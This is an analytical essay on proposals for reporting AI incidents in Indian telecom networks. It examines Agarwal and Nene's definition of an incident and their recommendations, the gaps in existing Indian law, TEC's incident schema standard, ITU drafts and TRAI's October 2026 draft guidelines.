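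*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains why some of this conflict is unavoidable. If the true rate of an outcome differs between groups, a model that carries any information about the outcome cannot equalise both the groups' shares and their error rates. The study also shows how a ratio can mislead. On data from the lender Lending Club, a fairness constraint moved disparate impact from 2.778 to 0.973, close to parity, by making the model predict default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile. An auditor using an index that depends so heavily on disparate impact could easily mistake that for success.

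The score's best chance of wider use is the ITU's draft recommendation on conversational AI, known as E.AIQ, but the evidence that the draft includes the score comes from Agarwal and Nene themselves. The public summary in the ITU's *Framework for quality evaluation of conversational AI (C-AI) system* (2020) describes indicators for rating the service quality of chatbots and virtual assistants but does not mention the score. The ITU registered the project in September 2020, before the Fairness Score paper appeared, so the score must be a later addition.

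India and the French operator Orange support the project, which was still under study in September 2025 with a target date of 2026. Agarwal's department, the Department of Telecommunications (India), submitted a new version of the text, *Evolved baseline text ITU-T E.AIQ* (2026), in May 2026. TU Berlin had also sent the same study group its *Comments on Draft ITU-T Rec. E.AIQ on a framework for quality evaluation* (2025) in August 2025. The ITU restricts both documents to registered users, so the public can't tell whether the score is still in the draft or whether the Berlin researchers discussed it.

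## Legal analysis of AI failures in telecom networks

Indian telecom operators must report a security incident within six hours, but Agarwal and Nene find no law that requires operators to report an AI model that simply works badly. In their 2026 article, the two propose adding this requirement to the existing telecom rules.

Agarwal and Nene base their analysis on legal texts. They acknowledge that data on AI failures in Indian telecom are scarce, and their 22 examples are illustrations, not documented cases. The article is therefore evidence of what the law omits, but not of how often these failures happen or how much harm they do. The accepted manuscript keeps the 2025 preprint's core argument and its exact definition of an incident. They added two industry sources, an O-RAN Alliance report on testing AI in networks and an Ericsson white paper on trustworthy AI.

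### What counts as an incident

Agarwal and Nene define a telecommunications AI incident as any event, circumstance or malfunction involving an AI system in a telecom network or service that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
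- harm to people, property or the environment

The cause can be deliberate or accidental. The table compares their threshold with the OECD's definition of an AI incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which companies must report.

| Type of effect | Agarwal and Nene | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network failure | Any disruption or degradation | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
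| Bias | Bias in an automated process | Violation of human rights or of laws protecting rights | Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights |
| Physical harm | Any harm to people | Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |

Agarwal and Nene argue that the OECD and EU thresholds are both too high for everyday telecom failures. They are right about the EU threshold, since an operator can usually reverse a network fault. Their objection to the OECD threshold is weaker, because that threshold covers disruption that is neither serious nor irreversible.

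They sort incidents into three groups. The first covers failures that are neither security incidents nor data breaches, such as a maintenance model missing a hardware fault. The second covers security incidents, such as an attacker designing inputs to evade an AI intrusion detector. The third covers data protection incidents, such as a chatbot revealing a customer's private information.

The first group is the main reason for the article, and it could be large. At a summit in February 2026, the panel chairman M. P. Tangirala said that AI-based tracking had helped disconnect 2.1 million phone numbers, according to Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* (2026). If 1% of those disconnections were mistakes, 21,000 numbers would have been cut off without any attack or data leak.

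The definition is too broad to serve as a reporting rule by itself. Its third part requires no harm, and many AI systems occasionally produce unpredictable outcomes. Agarwal and Nene's examples include a customer-service system that mishears a caller, which could happen thousands of times a day. An operator would still have to decide when a run of small errors becomes an "event", although Agarwal and Nene say their definition would leave operators in no doubt about what to report.

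One of their examples, AI-written phishing messages aimed at telecom staff or customers, doesn't fit their definition of an incident, because the attacker's AI system may have no connection with the operator's network or services.

### A slow district under Indian law

Suppose an operator's traffic model learns from old records that a rural district needs little capacity. People there can still make calls and load web pages, but their service is consistently slower than in the next district. On Agarwal and Nene's reading, none of the laws they examine requires the operator to report this.

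Agarwal and Nene begin with the 2013 rules for CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team. Under these rules, a "cyber security incident" violates a security policy, and the slow model doesn't violate one. A broader category, the "cyber incident", includes events that impair the availability of a service. Agarwal and Nene accept that a complete outage caused by AI would qualify. But they argue that a slow, working service would not, because the rules focus on security and the reportable incidents they list are events such as unauthorised access.

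A lawyer could dispute part of that reading, because the definition of a cyber incident also mentions events that undermine public confidence, and a network that keeps underserving rural areas might have that effect. The list of reportable incidents supports Agarwal and Nene's argument better, since an operator could point out that it doesn't include slow service.

The telecom rules of 2024 are narrower. The cyber security rules and the critical infrastructure rules both require operators to report a security incident within six hours. The cyber security rules define such an incident as an event that poses a real or potential risk to telecom cyber security. A badly trained model can slow down a district's network without creating that risk.

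The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 requires a report only after a breach of personal data. The traffic model may have used customers' data, but nobody has stolen, altered or lost any.

These laws have changed somewhat since Agarwal and Nene analysed them. In November 2025 the government finalised the data protection rules, which the two had read in draft, but the duty to report still applies only when there is a breach. In October 2025 it also amended the telecom cyber security rules, mainly to tackle fraud involving phone numbers. Neither change appears to cover the case of the slow district.

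Agarwal and Nene don't examine TRAI's rules on service quality, which may be more relevant to this case. TRAI sets minimum standards and collects performance figures from operators, so it might notice the slow service even without an AI law. However, a statewide average could hide poor service in one district, and the figures would not show that an AI model caused it. There is still a legal gap, but it is probably smaller than the article suggests.

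### Missing records and the 2024 papers

Operators also have reasons not to volunteer information. Agarwal and Nene list the cost of investigating, a shortage of trained staff, fear of legal consequences and the risk of losing customers. An operator that shares its failures may also help competitors that share nothing. Most of these reasons come from research on cybersecurity and medicine, so it would be useful to interview telecom engineers to check whether they apply to telecom. But Agarwal and Nene identify two problems that AI makes worse. The cause of a complex model's error can be very hard to find, and an "AI failure" attracts more public attention than an ordinary software fault.

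Existing databases can't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository depend on public submissions, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from the news. A fault that engineers notice and fix inside a network is unlikely to appear in any of them.

The 2024 conference papers had already discussed the weaknesses of these databases. Agarwal and Nene (2025) reviewed the open-access databases in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, and their legal article cites that paper as evidence that the records are heavily skewed towards North America and Europe.

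In a more practical paper, Agarwal and Nene proposed a common format for incident records. It consists of a schema, a fixed set of fields for each record, and a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for filling them in. The schema added fields missing from existing databases, including incident severity. If one operator records a fault as "congestion" and another records the same kind of fault as "poor service quality", a regulator can't easily count them together. A common format solves that problem, but only if operators submit records.

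### The eight recommendations

The first of the article's eight recommendations is to make operators report high-risk AI incidents under the Telecommunications Act, 2023. Customers and other affected people could report voluntarily. Agarwal and Nene suggest a trial in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled test that the Act already allows. The trial would show how many reports the definition produces and how long each one takes.

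Limiting the duty to high-risk incidents would reduce the burden on operators, but Agarwal and Nene don't say which incidents are high-risk. They propose grading AI systems as low, limited, high or unacceptable risk, but a system's grade doesn't determine how serious a particular failure is, since a high-risk system can have a trivial fault. The slow district might not count as a high-risk incident, in which case their rule would miss the sort of failure they criticise existing law for missing.

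Second, they recommend giving an existing body, such as TEC or TRAI, responsibility for AI incidents. That body would write the reporting guidelines, run a secure and anonymised database, work with operators and researchers to study the causes of failures, and penalise operators that don't comply. Using an existing body would be cheaper than creating a new one, and TEC already has engineers who write telecom standards.

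Agarwal has an institutional interest in this proposal because he is a DoT official proposing a larger role for the DoT's technical arm, where he used to work. His reasons may still be good, but the article also contains an argument against choosing TEC. Agarwal and Nene warn that a government department could have conflicts of interest, so they prefer a specialised technical body under some government oversight. TEC is specialised, but it is part of the DoT, which is also responsible for the state-owned operator BSNL. TEC would collect sensitive reports from BSNL's competitors and decide whether to penalise BSNL. TRAI would be better for enforcement because it is separate from the DoT, perhaps with TEC providing technical advice.

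The power to impose penalties could also discourage honest reports. In American aviation, pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. Agarwal and Nene cite aviation as a field that learns from its incidents, but they would have the same agency collect reports and impose penalties.

They try to address this fear by protecting operators from liability for reports made in good faith and giving them access to anonymised findings from the rest of the industry. This is one of their better ideas, because an operator that expects punishment for every fault it discloses has a reason not to look for faults. But they don't say what the protection would cover. Shielding an operator from a regulator's fine is different from stopping customers from claiming compensation. A narrow rule could prevent the report from being used as evidence while still letting customers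 sue over the failure.

The other five recommendations are less contentious:

- Operators would assess the risks of their AI systems at set intervals and before major upgrades.
- The agency would remove personal details, business secrets and the reporter's identity from shared records.
- It would also develop a common taxonomy for telecom incidents.
- India's mandatory testing of telecom equipment would include AI fairness, robustness and security.
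- India would work through the ITU to extend international cooperation on cyber incidents to other AI failures.

The equipment proposal could be expensive, since a model may change after certification. Agarwal and Nene suggest future research on phased schedules for operators with fewer resources, but they don't estimate the cost of any of the eight proposals.

### TEC's standard for incident records

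TEC was working on a common format for recording AI incidents before the legal article appeared in the journal. In June 2025, Grover (2025) described a draft in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* that covered system failures, unexpected results and harmful automated decisions. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* reported that TEC wanted to encourage learning rather than punish those who reported incidents, and that it planned to take the standard to other sectors and to the ITU.

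TEC released the final version in December 2025. TEC's head, Syed Tausif Abbas, explained the format at the February 2026 summit, in the session that Digital Watch transcribed. Each record has 30 key fields, including the AI application, its purpose, the harm and, if known, the cause. The categories cover the type of incident, the affected part of the network and the severity (critical, high, moderate or low). The submitter's details are redacted later.

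Abbas said the standard was voluntary and did not tell operators how to fix a fault. He compared it to the early days of computer security, when emergency response teams began collecting incident data only after incidents had started. Mathan Babu Kasilingam, a security and privacy officer at Vodafone in India, replied that operators already recorded such events internally. He thought a shared format could still help other companies and make the records more consistent.

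In an April 2026 gazette notice, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (2026) listed the standard under section 19 of the Telecommunications Act as TEC 57090:2025, "Schema and Taxonomy of an AI Incident Database in Telecommunications and Critical Digital Infrastructure". The notice gives the standard official recognition but does not itself require operators to report anything. It also oddly describes the document, which sets out a database format, as a standard for "telecommunication equipment".

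The title nearly matches that of Agarwal and Nene's 2024 paper on schema and taxonomy. Both documents pair a schema with a taxonomy and record severity, and Agarwal had worked at TEC. TEC probably drew on the paper, or on the same work behind it, but the gazette notice lists no author. The similarities don't establish how many of the 30 fields came from the paper.

The ITU's work programme lists Agarwal first among the three editors of *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks*. The ITU registered the project in November 2025, shortly before TEC released its standard, with a target date of July 2026. The draft applies the same approach to cable networks, including failures in personalised services and in the systems that control access to paid channels. In June 2026, India's Department of Telecommunications submitted *Proposed revision in draft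 new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC*. The ITU restricts the text to registered users.

### TRAI's draft guidelines of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, TRAI proposed making some incident reports compulsory. The proposal can be compared with Agarwal and Nene's recommendations using the fullest press account, Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.

| Question | Agarwal and Nene | TRAI's draft |
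|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Operators; customers and vendors may do so voluntarily | Operators and other authorised telecom entities |
| What? | High-risk incidents, not precisely defined | Critical and high-severity incidents, with criteria still to come |
| To whom? | A designated body such as TEC or TRAI | TRAI |
| How fast? | No deadline proposed | Within a deadline still to be set |

TRAI would classify AI systems as high, medium or low risk and separately sort incidents into four levels of severity, a distinction Agarwal and Nene do not clearly make. A minor fault in an important system therefore need not be reported. Operators would also keep central databases of AI incidents and related customer complaints.

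Whether TRAI would learn of the slow district depends on the missing criteria. If TRAI treats persistent poor service as "moderate", the operator would record it but not report it. TRAI would then learn about dramatic failures but miss many of the gradual ones that concern Agarwal and Nene. Requiring operators to send yearly totals of their less severe incidents would reduce that problem with little extra work.

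TRAI would also hold operators accountable for AI they buy from vendors. This would prevent an operator from blaming its vendor, but the vendor may be the only company able to explain why the model failed. Agarwal and Nene would only encourage vendors to report. Under either system, operators would need contracts that require vendors to share the relevant information.

The draft's four severity levels match those in TEC's standard, and its description of the risks is close to Agarwal and Nene's. According to Free Press Journal, TRAI warned that algorithmic bias, unexpected model behaviour and cyberattacks could weaken networks, especially critical infrastructure. Agarwal and Nene list biased algorithms, unintended model behaviour and adversarial attacks in the same order and make the same point about critical components. TRAI's staff may have read their article, but similar wording in a newspaper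 summary doesn't prove it.

Other origins are also plausible. Agarwal and Nene note that TRAI had already recommended risk-based regulation in July 2023. In 2026, TRAI said it aimed to apply the national AI governance guidelines of February 2026 to telecom, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). CeRAI's *AI Incident Reporting*, by researchers at IIT Madras, also sets out a national reporting system with its own database authority and reporting form.

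Early coverage of the draft focused more on costs than on legal objections. In *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, Baburajan K (2026) wrote that operators might have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cybersecurity and training. Reliance Jio had raised a broader objection in an earlier consultation, asking TRAI to wait for an advisory body and agreed principles of responsible AI before making any recommendations (RJIL, 2022). The national guidelines now provide a set of principles, which weakens that argument for delay.

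Comments on the draft were due by 27 November 2026, and the proposals were not binding during the consultation. Operators can't properly estimate the cost of reporting until TRAI defines the severity levels and sets the deadlines.
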